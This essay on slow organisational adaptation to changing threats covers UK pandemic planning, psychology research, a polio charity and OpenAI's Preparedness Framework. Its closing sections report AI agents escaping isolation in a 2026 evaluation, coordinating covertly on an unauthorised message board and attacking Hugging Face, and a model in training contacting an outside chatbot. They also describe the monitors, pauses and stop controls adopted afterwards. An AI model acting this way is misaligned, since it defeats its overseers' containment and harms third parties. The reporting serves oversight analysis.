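Hallett wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in a review for the government in 2021. This makes sense for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their probabilities well. But there are far more conceivable disasters than any government can afford to prepare for, and any ranking of them depends on some judgement of how likely they are, as does the view that influenza remains the greatest risk.

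### What the influenza plan was still good for

Officials had described the 2011 strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Parts of it did apply to a coronavirus, including the advice on hand-washing, close contacts and staying at home. Hallett commended its aims of limiting harm to society and the economy as well as to health. The strategy also said that plans should suit a wide range of scenarios and not only the reasonable worst case, but it did not set out what different scenarios would require. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that influenza had proved "an imperfect model for Covid-19".

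Preparation for research can still be useful if the disease changes. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak begins. Whitty thought the UK put more emphasis on research early in the pandemic than most comparable countries did. But the national infection survey, which Vallance said people around the world came to admire, had to start from scratch.

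Nobody can say with much confidence how well the strategy would have adapted, because the government dropped it instead of adapting it.

### Changes since the pandemic

The government had started to revise its methods before the inquiry reported. The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the national risk assessment and recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 assessment included more generic scenarios for pandemics and new infections, and new guidance on vulnerable groups. But Hallett found no apparent reference in it to the connections between risks.

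In July 2024 she recommended that the UK's four governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a range of scenarios, covering different risks and different versions of each. The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030 are a set of this kind. She also called on the four governments to correct the other four flaws, to hold a national pandemic exercise and reassess strategy at least every three years, and to have "red teams" from outside government challenge official advice. All four governments have responded, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on implementation.

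The main result so far is the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (March 2026), which replaced the influenza strategy after more than 14 years. It starts from five main routes of transmission (respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes) rather than from one disease. This is closer to capabilities-based planning, since a tracing service can work against a virus that nobody has yet identified. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the UK Government promises new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, more restocking of protective equipment, and a draft bill with legal powers suited to a range of pathogens.

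The government also tested its response in autumn 2025 through Exercise Pegasus, which involved every government department and lasted several weeks. The Welsh Government calls it the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK. Full reports are due at the end of 2026.

Much of the rest is unfinished. The UK Government describes the new strategy as a way to rebuild readiness by 2030, not as a pandemic response plan. The Department of Health and Social Care has told a parliamentary committee that its planning now covers all pathogens with pandemic potential. But according to a passage quoted in *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, a hostile commentary from Trust the Evidence, the government still has to adapt its respiratory response plan for pathogens that spread in other ways. Until it does, a milder form of the old assumption remains, with respiratory disease in place of influenza. Oversight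 has also slipped in Scotland, where ministers had planned to review pandemic preparations together every six months. In early 2026 they received a written update instead of meeting, and according to the Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), by July they had not set a date for the next meeting.

The UK still uses reasonable worst-case scenarios. Xinhua's *Pandemic respiratory infections remain greatest threat to UK health security* (2026) reports that the UK Health Security Agency published its first Health Security Risk Assessment in June 2026, covering seven categories of hazard. In one worst case, a new influenza strain causes symptoms in more than half the population, much as in the 2014 scenario. In another, the Asian tiger mosquito settles in London and the southern ports, and people catch dengue in the UK for the first time. The assessment covers a much wider range of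 hazards than the old pair of scenarios, but one worst case for each hazard would meet only part of the recommendation, which also covers different versions of the same threat.

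## Why organisations are slow to notice that a threat has changed

Both the American and the British plans stayed in place despite warnings from people who knew them well. One American general had concluded by 1988 that the Cold War was over, and British officials knew by 2018 that the influenza strategy needed updating. Such delays may come partly from how people judge events that are becoming rarer, which psychologists have tested directly. Habits, careers and budgets probably matter too, though the evidence for them is weaker. An organisation is also sometimes right to change its plans slowly.

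### Finding threats as they become rarer

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people keep the same definition of a threat as threats become rarer. In one experiment, 48 Harvard students saw computer-generated faces for half a second each and decided whether each person was a threat. The researchers used a scale of 60 faces, from not very threatening to very threatening, which they had built from faces that other people had rated. At first, half of the faces shown came from the threatening end of the scale. After 200 faces, one group continued with the same mix for another 600. For the other group, the researchers cut the threatening share in steps, to 6% by the 351st face.

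The first group judged a given face the same way at the end as at the beginning. The second group started to see threats in faces they would earlier have judged harmless. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change, meaning that people widen a category as examples of it become rarer.

They found the same effect with dots that ranged from purple to blue, and with research proposals that students approved or rejected as if they sat on an ethics board. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. Students rejected ambiguous proposals more often once plainly unethical ones had become rare.

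| What students judged | Students | What changed | Coefficient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dot blue? | 21 | Blue dots became rarer | 12.5 (8.9 to 16.1) |
| Is the dot blue? | 39 | The same, after a warning that they would | 21.7 (17.8 to 25.8) |
| Is the dot blue? | 91 | Rarer, with no special instruction | 22.0 (18.4 to 25.5) |
| | | Rarer, with an instruction to be consistent | 27.8 (23.7 to 31.9) |
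| | | Rarer, with the instruction and a cash prize | 15.3 (12.1 to 18.4) |
| Is the dot blue? | 37 | Rarer in steps | 15.9 (11.6 to 20.4) |
| | | Rarer all at once | 15.3 (11.0 to 19.5) |
| Is the dot blue? | 22 | Blue dots became more common | −8.1 (−12.3 to −4.1) |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | Threatening faces became rarer | 4.8 (3.1 to 6.5) |
| Should this study go ahead? | 84 | Unethical proposals became rarer | 5.1 (3.1 to 7.1) |

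Each coefficient comes from a statistical model and measures how much more the students' answers shifted over the session, at given points on the scale, than in a group whose mix stayed the same. Zero would mean no difference, and the negative figure means the category narrowed. The coefficients don't show how many faces the students misjudged, and comparing the coefficients for dots with those for faces or proposals would mean little.

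Levari and colleagues stress that neither instructions nor money removed the effect. In their figures, though, the effect was about 30% smaller among students who could win one of five $10 prizes for consistency than among students given no special instruction. Students who were asked to be consistent but offered no prize showed a larger effect than those given no special instruction.

An organisation that counts the threats its own staff identify could underestimate its success if the staff start to apply a broader standard. Suppose that inspectors review 1,000 reports a year, correctly flag 500 as serious, and some years later flag 200. If only 60 of those 200 would have counted as serious under the old standard, the number of serious reports has fallen by 88% by that standard, but the official count has fallen by only 60%. The inspectors could detect the problem by mixing old reports in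 with the new ones and checking whether they still reach the same verdicts on them.

The students, however, never learned whether their answers were right. In experiments where people do find out, they usually make the opposite error and overlook more of what they are looking for as it becomes rare. People searching simulated airport baggage, for example, missed far more guns and knives when these appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tried to explain the conflict by having people judge dots with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the results called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. In an earlier pilot, the effect size was 0.6 standard deviations for the increase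 without feedback and 1.2 for the decrease with it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "yes" less. On this account, an intelligence analyst who never learns which warnings were sound may keep finding threats, while a baggage screener who learns that nearly every alarm was false may start to miss real weapons. People guarding against rare catastrophes tend to be in the analyst's position, because stopping a suspected attack early can destroy the evidence of whether it would have happened.

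The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point to studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on a similar task, and it had the opposite bias. When one category became rare, the network recognised 61% of its members, compared with almost all of the common category. The network was far simpler than current AI systems, but the result suggests that automated screening may not make the same mistakes as the staff it replaces.

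### Falling back on habit

An organisation can notice a new threat and still respond as if it were the old one. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued that individuals, groups and organisations react in similar ways when their vital interests are threatened. Under threat, they take in less information, and control passes to fewer people higher up. Both changes push them towards the response they have practised most. Staw and colleagues based this threat-rigidity thesis on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress, rather than new data.

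Practised responses are often good ones. A fire crew, for example, should not redesign its drill while a house is burning. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a review for emergency managers, acknowledges that habitual responses can be effective but finds that they often work badly against a large, unforeseen, new threat. Threat rigidity is therefore most worrying when a threat changes form, because the old response looks relevant and people already know how to carry it out.

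A decline in the threat can also cause rigidity, since it may endanger an organisation whose budget and jobs depend on fighting that threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) treated downsizing as a threat to the organisation itself when they applied the threat-rigidity thesis to a company that was cutting staff.

Researchers have used the thesis for forty years without settling how far it holds. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the research and found that it had often strayed from the original assumptions and done little to develop the theory. They call for work on which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk, suggests instead that people who face a loss often gamble to avoid it. George (2006) combined the two theories to predict how managers respond to threats to their organisation's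 legitimacy. British ministers also do not fit a simple version of the thesis, since they dropped their influenza plan in 2020 almost as soon as they needed it.

### A charity after its disease

The American charity now called the March of Dimes faced an unusually clear decline in its dominant risk. President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. By the early 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, run almost entirely by volunteers. It paid for patients' care and for research, including the work of Jonas Salk, whose vaccine was tested in a 1954 trial involving 1.8 million schoolchildren. The United States licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955. The Lasker Foundation's *O'Connor, Basil* gives an average of 38,700 American polio cases a year from 1950 to 1954, and 5,500 in 1957.

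The foundation was quick to notice the change. According to the March of Dimes' own history, its president, Basil O'Connor, had spent five years preparing the next move when he announced a new mission, preventing birth defects, in July 1958, so he must have started in about 1953, before the vaccine trial. Mary Lasker, who campaigned for medical research, recalled in a Columbia University oral history that on the day of the vaccine announcement he was already talking about moving into mental health. O'Connor had advantages that few planners have. Doctors could count polio cases, and the vaccine's success was front-page news, so neither he nor his donors could easily have missed the change.

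Finding a new purpose was harder. Donations for the polio programme shrank after the vaccines, leaving the local chapters short of money, according to Arizona State University. *Marching to a Different Mission*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that the foundation first broadened its mission and lost donations, volunteers and public support, then recovered once it narrowed its work to birth defects. The charity's own history mentions careful study and opinion polls but not this setback.

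O'Connor changed the foundation's purpose and kept the organisation, including its volunteers, fundraisers and links to researchers. He could have closed it, or kept its original purpose and fought polio overseas. The virus went on circulating elsewhere in the Americas until 1991. The sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers in a book published in 1957, between the vaccine and the new mission. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *The Volunteers*, a review of the book, reports that he examined what satisfied people about the work and how they shaped the charity's future. His last chapter considered what happens to an organisation that has fulfilled its function. Volunteers who enjoy working together have a reason to continue even after the disease they joined to fight has gone.

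Keeping the organisation may have been worthwhile. It paid for genetics research and treatment centres, and later campaigned for rubella vaccination and for folic acid, which helps prevent some birth defects. But good work on a new problem doesn't show that the old one still needed the same money. Supporters could have asked whether they would found a birth defects charity if none existed. If so, using a working network was a quick way to create one.

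In 2003 the charity, which had continued after beating one problem, began a campaign to cut the rate of premature birth by at least 15% by 2010. The rate kept rising, and the charity extended the campaign to 2020. Both decisions to continue may have been right, but an outsider could not tell from them whether the threat had grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

### Unequal blame and narrow measurements

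The people who know a threat best usually depend on it for their work. An engineer who has spent twenty years on flood defences is the obvious person to ask whether floods still matter, but may have no other job to go to if they don't. Even an honest engineer may overstate the threat, because most threats leave room for doubt and people tend to settle doubtful questions in their own favour.

Leaders can make this worse. Kerr (1975) described reward systems that punish the behaviour people say they want. In one of his examples, American voters want candidates to be specific but withhold support from those who say frankly where the money will come from. Similarly, a minister who asks for an honest assessment and then abolishes the team that reports a decline teaches other teams not to report one. Promising staff other work before asking for the assessment would remove some of the pressure.

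Officials also tend to get more blame for closing a programme too early than for keeping it too long. If disaster follows a closure, there will be victims and perhaps an inquiry. The cost of running a programme for ten years too long is spread over many taxpayers, and nobody can point to the day when the mistake occurred.

Suppose a decision-maker loses E by closing a programme wrongly and L by keeping it needlessly. Closing is the better choice only if the probability that the decline is real exceeds E / (E + L). In the invented river town, the loss from closing wrongly was twice the loss from keeping the programme needlessly, so the council needed to be two-thirds sure. A councillor who expects nine times as much blame for closing wrongly as for keeping the programme needlessly will wait until the probability is 90%, which protects the councillor but is worse for the town. Moving from 67%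 to 90% requires evidence for a decline that is four and a half times as strong, and if dry years are the only evidence, that takes more than 80 of them.

That calculation describes an incentive but does not prove that officials act on it. Officials can also be blamed for doing too much. In 1990 Congress was attacking the Pentagon for overspending, and such pressure may lead an official to scale back defences too soon.

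Organisations budget for measurements as well as staff, and they usually keep measuring the old threat. A clinic that tests patients only for influenza will record few infections during a coronavirus outbreak. Counting all sick patients might not reveal the change either, because the total could be the same as usual. To notice the new disease, someone has to pay for tests that will mostly find nothing, and that spending is hard to justify.

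### When slowness is reasonable

Even an organisation with perfect incentives would show some of this slowness. If a programme takes years to rebuild and the evidence of decline is weak, keeping it can be the better choice even when the threat has probably fallen. An organisation that reacted to every quiet year would also spend much of its time dismantling programmes and rebuilding them. The polio foundation lost supporters when it first tried to take on a new mission, which suggests that an early change can still go badly.

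An outsider who sees an unchanged plan therefore can't tell whether its owners are being prudent or are stuck. It helps to ask what they are doing to find out whether the threat has changed. Suppose the river town's council is 60% sure that the flood risk has fallen. Closing the programme would gain 3 units a year if the risk has fallen and lose 6 if it has not. On average, closing would lose 0.6 units a year, so the council should keep the programme. But if a survey could show whether the risk had fallen before this year's decision, the council would have a 60% chance of gaining 3 units by closing safely, so the survey would be worth up to 1.8 units in the first year alone. The council would struggle to justify refusing a survey that costs much less than that.

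Waiting is also easier to justify when the organisation has named its signposts. Others can hold a team to its word if it says it will close the programme after two independent inspections of the dam, but a team that says only that it needs more evidence can keep saying so indefinitely.

### Mistaking prevention for safety

Organisations and the public can also relax their precautions too readily, because successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. In 1952, the worst year of the American epidemics, nearly 58,000 people caught polio and 3,000 died, according to TIME. In 1959, four years after a vaccine became available, O'Connor complained that 98 million Americans had not had a single dose. In Washburn Review's *People fail to take Salk vaccine shots*, he called the neglect "a national disgrace" and said surplus vaccine was spoiling on the shelves. His charity had announced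 its new mission the year before.

The vaccine's success may have led some people to stop fearing polio and go unvaccinated, but O'Connor's total doesn't distinguish them from people who had never worried about it. Many of the unvaccinated may never have felt at risk, since the disease was widely known as infantile paralysis. Mawdsley (2016) describes how few teenagers sought the vaccine, even with celebrities promoting it.

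Anyone who skips the vaccine because cases are rare makes the same mistake as the councillor who wanted to sell the pumps because the streets were dry. Both assume the threat has gone, when it would return if the protection ended. Each person who skips the vaccine for this reason also makes the disease a little more likely to return. Levari and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which students kept seeing threats that had become rare.

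Researchers can test a vaccine by comparing people who have had it with people who have not, but an army or an AI company has no unprotected copy of itself to compare against. It can count the attacks that its defences stopped, if the defences record them, or hire testers to attack a copy of the system with the defences switched off. It can also relax one safeguard in one place for a limited time, provided that a failure there would be small and reversible. It cannot risk that experiment with a threat that could kill thousands of people the first time it got through, so it has to rely on indirect evidence.

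### Drift in AI safety research

Some people in AI safety worry that their field could neglect its main problem without anyone deciding to. As models become more capable, AI companies hire more safety researchers to work on their products. This work is interesting and increasingly important, and it deals with behaviour that anyone can observe in current systems. More speculative questions, such as whether a powerful system can be built to pursue goals and still accept correction, may then get less attention. If an unsolved problem of that kind matters most for future systems, work on it could shrink as the problem becomes urgent.

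AI tools may also make organisations slower to notice that a threat has changed. Researchers now use AI agents to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, so projects that the agents handle well move faster, and researchers who choose other projects will look slow beside their colleagues. Because so many researchers use the same few models, a bias in those models could steer much of the field at once, and people might mistake the resulting agreement for independent confirmation.

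This argument describes what could happen, without measurements showing that the drift has occurred. It also depends on the neglected questions being the right ones. Researchers can test how current models behave, and a field that moved towards them may have been correcting years of speculation about machines that nobody had built. Researchers could find out which description is closer by tracking how much work still addresses problems that current models do not display, and whether groups that rely less on AI agents choose different questions.

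One proposed hedge is for funders to reserve a substantial minority of their money for varied approaches, including research that current models do badly. Funders would first have to find out which research that is, and would have to check again as the models improved.

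## How OpenAI's list of tracked risks changed from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has revised its list of severe risks once since 2023. The list is the core of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and the safeguards it needs before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, the use of AI to change what people believe or do, from the list. In August 2026 it promised to revise its approach again, after its models' cyber capabilities had risen quickly and some of those models had attacked another company during testing. Cyber risk had been on the list from the start.

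### Two versions of the list

When OpenAI set up its preparedness team in 2023, it called the understanding of catastrophic AI risk "nascent" and planned to keep updating its assessments. Its first framework, published that December, covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, a model's ability to act, spread and improve itself without human help. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in every category. With safeguards in place, a model had to be graded medium or lower in every category to be released, and high or lower to be developed further.

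Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

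To be tracked, a risk must now meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the capability that makes the harm possible.
- Severe: at least one plausible version of the threat meets the definition of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost and with the same skills, using the tools of 2021.
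- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to head it off once it has begun.

OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria for tracking. It put five other capabilities into "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. These are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without direction), sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation (a model copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

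OpenAI moved nuclear threats to the waiting list because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without access to classified information, even though it expected these threats to be of "substantially greater severity". Whether a risk is tracked therefore depends partly on how well the company can measure it. That makes sense for a document that ties safeguards to measured thresholds, but it means the list of tracked risks is not a ranking of dangers.

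| Category in 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Governance framework for regulators, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Biological and chemical threats | Tracked | Listed, with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Research category | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Persuasion | Removed | Listed as harmful manipulation, without tiers |
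| Model autonomy: self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control, with three tiers |
| Model autonomy: acting alone and self-replication | Two research categories | Part of loss of control, with exploratory tiers |

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria for tracked risks, particularly the definition of severe harm, but it never claimed that the risk had declined. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as the laws on labelling AI-generated media that it was supporting in Florida and California.

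According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would now handle persuasion by describing how its models should behave in its Model Spec, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. This moved much of the work from before a model's release to afterwards. An investigator can shut down a propaganda campaign only after finding it, and by then some people may have seen it. But OpenAI could not determine what to block from a high score on a test before release, because a model needs much the same skill to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory as to talk them into one.

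Critics objected at once. In *Fortune*'s April 2025 report, Oren Etzioni, who had founded a group that detected political deepfakes, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution thought OpenAI was ignoring context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous to groups such as children or people living under authoritarian governments.

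The severity criterion may not fully explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 framework also set its bar at either hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or harm to many people, and OpenAI included persuasion under it. OpenAI must have either changed its mind about how much harm persuasion could do or decided to apply its definition more strictly, but it published no analysis showing which.

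It is also odd that OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category. It intended these categories for capabilities that could "cause or contribute to severe harm" without meeting all the criteria. Its description of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. OpenAI therefore still recognised persuasion as part of another danger after it stopped tracking persuasion separately.

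### Evidence on AI persuasion

Elections in 2024 gave OpenAI's decision some support. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, examined cases that *WIRED* had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that material similar to the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. Stockwell (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. He found no clear sign that they had changed a result, though he worried that they left people less sure what to trust.

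These findings bear on the criteria that a risk be severe and net new. If faked pictures rarely go viral and anyone with editing software could have made something similar, AI has added little. But a count of viral posts leaves out private conversations, in which a chatbot can answer one person's particular doubts. The counts also reflect the models available in 2024. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 placed the persuasiveness of the model's written arguments at about the 80th to 90th percentile of people, below the level the company would have considered clearly superhuman.

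Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reported much stronger results in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better test than a questionnaire because people can say they agree without meaning it.

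The preprint is most relevant to whether the risk is measurable and net new. Researchers can evidently test persuasion against a demanding human standard. A campaign in 2021 could hire skilled canvassers, but not one for every voter, let alone one more persuasive than the professionals. If the results hold up, persuasion would be hard to exclude on either criterion.

The donation results are much weaker evidence about severity. A person who gives more to a cause after talking to an AI system has not suffered a severe harm, and donations do not show how many votes the same system could change against rival campaigns that also used AI. They also do not show that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, since opponents can reply and voters can change their minds, at least until polling day.

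The case for removal therefore now depends mainly on severity and, to a lesser extent, on whether the harm could be undone. OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe. If AI swung a national election, that would qualify only if it also led to one of these harms. Someone who thinks a stolen election is a catastrophe in itself disagrees with OpenAI about values, which experiments on persuasion cannot resolve.

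Manipulation is back among OpenAI's listed risks because regulators use a different list. In May 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, whose code of practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. The new framework's threshold for harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers, so no level of persuasive ability requires it to add safeguards. It still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and that framework still excludes persuasion.

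Some industry coverage has not kept up with changes to OpenAI's list. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the Preparedness Framework's high-risk areas, sixteen months after OpenAI removed it.

### Cyber risk moves to the front

The first test of version 2 was biological risk. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding testing. Cyber capability then rose from High to Critical in about seven months. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as its first with High cyber capability. On 7 August it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was, and it released the model two days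 later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Cyber risk displaced biological risk at OpenAI. It came to determine what the company could train and release, although nobody had shown that biological risk had fallen. Cyberattacks had not necessarily become the larger danger, because a model that reaches Critical in one category could not necessarily do more harm than a model that reaches High in another. Version 2 describes a biological threat at the Critical level that could kill millions.

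Because cybersecurity was already on the list, OpenAI had a threshold and a set of duties ready. Under Version 2, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in Version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It appears not to have made that update before it released Astra. Instead, it decided which safeguards were adequate while preparing the model for release.

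After the August assessment, OpenAI paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and let others continue. This arguably did not breach the instruction to halt, which applied to a model that had reached Critical, because in August OpenAI had only failed to rule that level out. By the time it confirmed the level, it believed its controls were good enough. The framework had not defined "good enough" in advance, so outsiders had no agreed standard for checking that belief.

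The safeguards also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. If cyber defences improve, this drawback will be a reason to relax the limits, so OpenAI will eventually need a way to decide when that is safe.

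### An attack before release

In July 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI warned about Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. They got around controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

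METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

The Preparedness Framework concentrated on models that OpenAI planned to release, which had to undergo tests for the tracked capabilities first. It also covered significant agents that only OpenAI's staff would use, and allowed the company to test a model during development if forecasts suggested a severe risk. But the attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's safeguards. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra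 was not involved in the attack.

The cyber threat had therefore also changed form. Much of the framework's planning for cyber risk concerned malicious customers, whom a company can deal with by training a model to refuse, watching accounts and checking identities. In July, the harm began inside the company's own test, with no malicious customer involved. Axios quotes OpenAI as saying, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had suitable safeguards but was not using them in the test. Because OpenAI tested its own safeguards, outsiders have reason to want the claim checked.

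OpenAI had foreseen something close to this. Version 2 warned that a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might bypass monitoring or sandboxing (confining a program to a closed environment), and that OpenAI might then be unable to track any other risk. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model. But long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards were both on the waiting list and had no thresholds of their own. Similarly, in 2013 British officials' advisers noted a gap in knowledge about new infections, but nobody wrote a scenario to fill it.

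Monitoring had the same gap and was not running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as large training runs. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it will miss dangers that arise in work the company considers low-risk.

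### Pauses and a promised rewrite

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then gradually restored the work. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

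The same statement described new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the work. The monitoring's 20% overhead is a share of the computing that runs the monitored models, not of all OpenAI's computing.

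OpenAI had reason to use the new system within weeks. On 20 September, a configuration fault gave a model in training limited access to the internet, and the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's report, the incident was detected within 15 minutes, human review began three minutes later and the work ended after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. It later shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

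In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework into a broader approach that covers training as well as release, with help from outside organisations. By then the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had closed its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. Constantin found that people agreed more about what the new arrangement was than about what to call it. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement now have separate leaders, who all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists may well judge their own subjects better than a general team would, but their three areas are exactly the three tracked categories, so nobody below Jain is obviously responsible for a danger outside the list.

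OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

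OpenAI published the fullest description of its new safeguards on 18 November, in the document on managing frontier risk from training to release. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different protections in each. During research, it depends on isolation and monitoring because it does not believe that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. Frontier training takes place without internet access. In the second stage, employees use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's code. Isolation offers less protection there, so alignment, automated filters and monitoring matter more. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review before entering the next stage.

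OpenAI also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report, says the control sits in the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a way to stop a particular experiment. This removes one source of delay, but someone still has to decide to use the control, and in September more than two hours passed between the start of human review and the end of the work.

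Organising safeguards by stage brings OpenAI closer to capabilities-based planning. A sealed training environment can contain a model whether the danger is a cyberattack or a threat nobody has thought of, while a filter for biological questions works against only one threat. OpenAI has also kept such filters, because isolation doesn't help once millions of people can use a model.

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, and its practice has moved well ahead of version 2, which is supposed to govern it. This is better than revising the rules and leaving practice unchanged, but staff can change a practice without telling anyone, whereas version 2 came with a log of changes.

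Outsiders may provide some of the missing scrutiny. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. OpenAI made the agreements under pressure, as California had just sued it, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

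### Rules for standing down

AI companies have written far more about when to add safeguards than about when to remove them. OpenAI's one explicit rule for lowering safeguards, in version 2, lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

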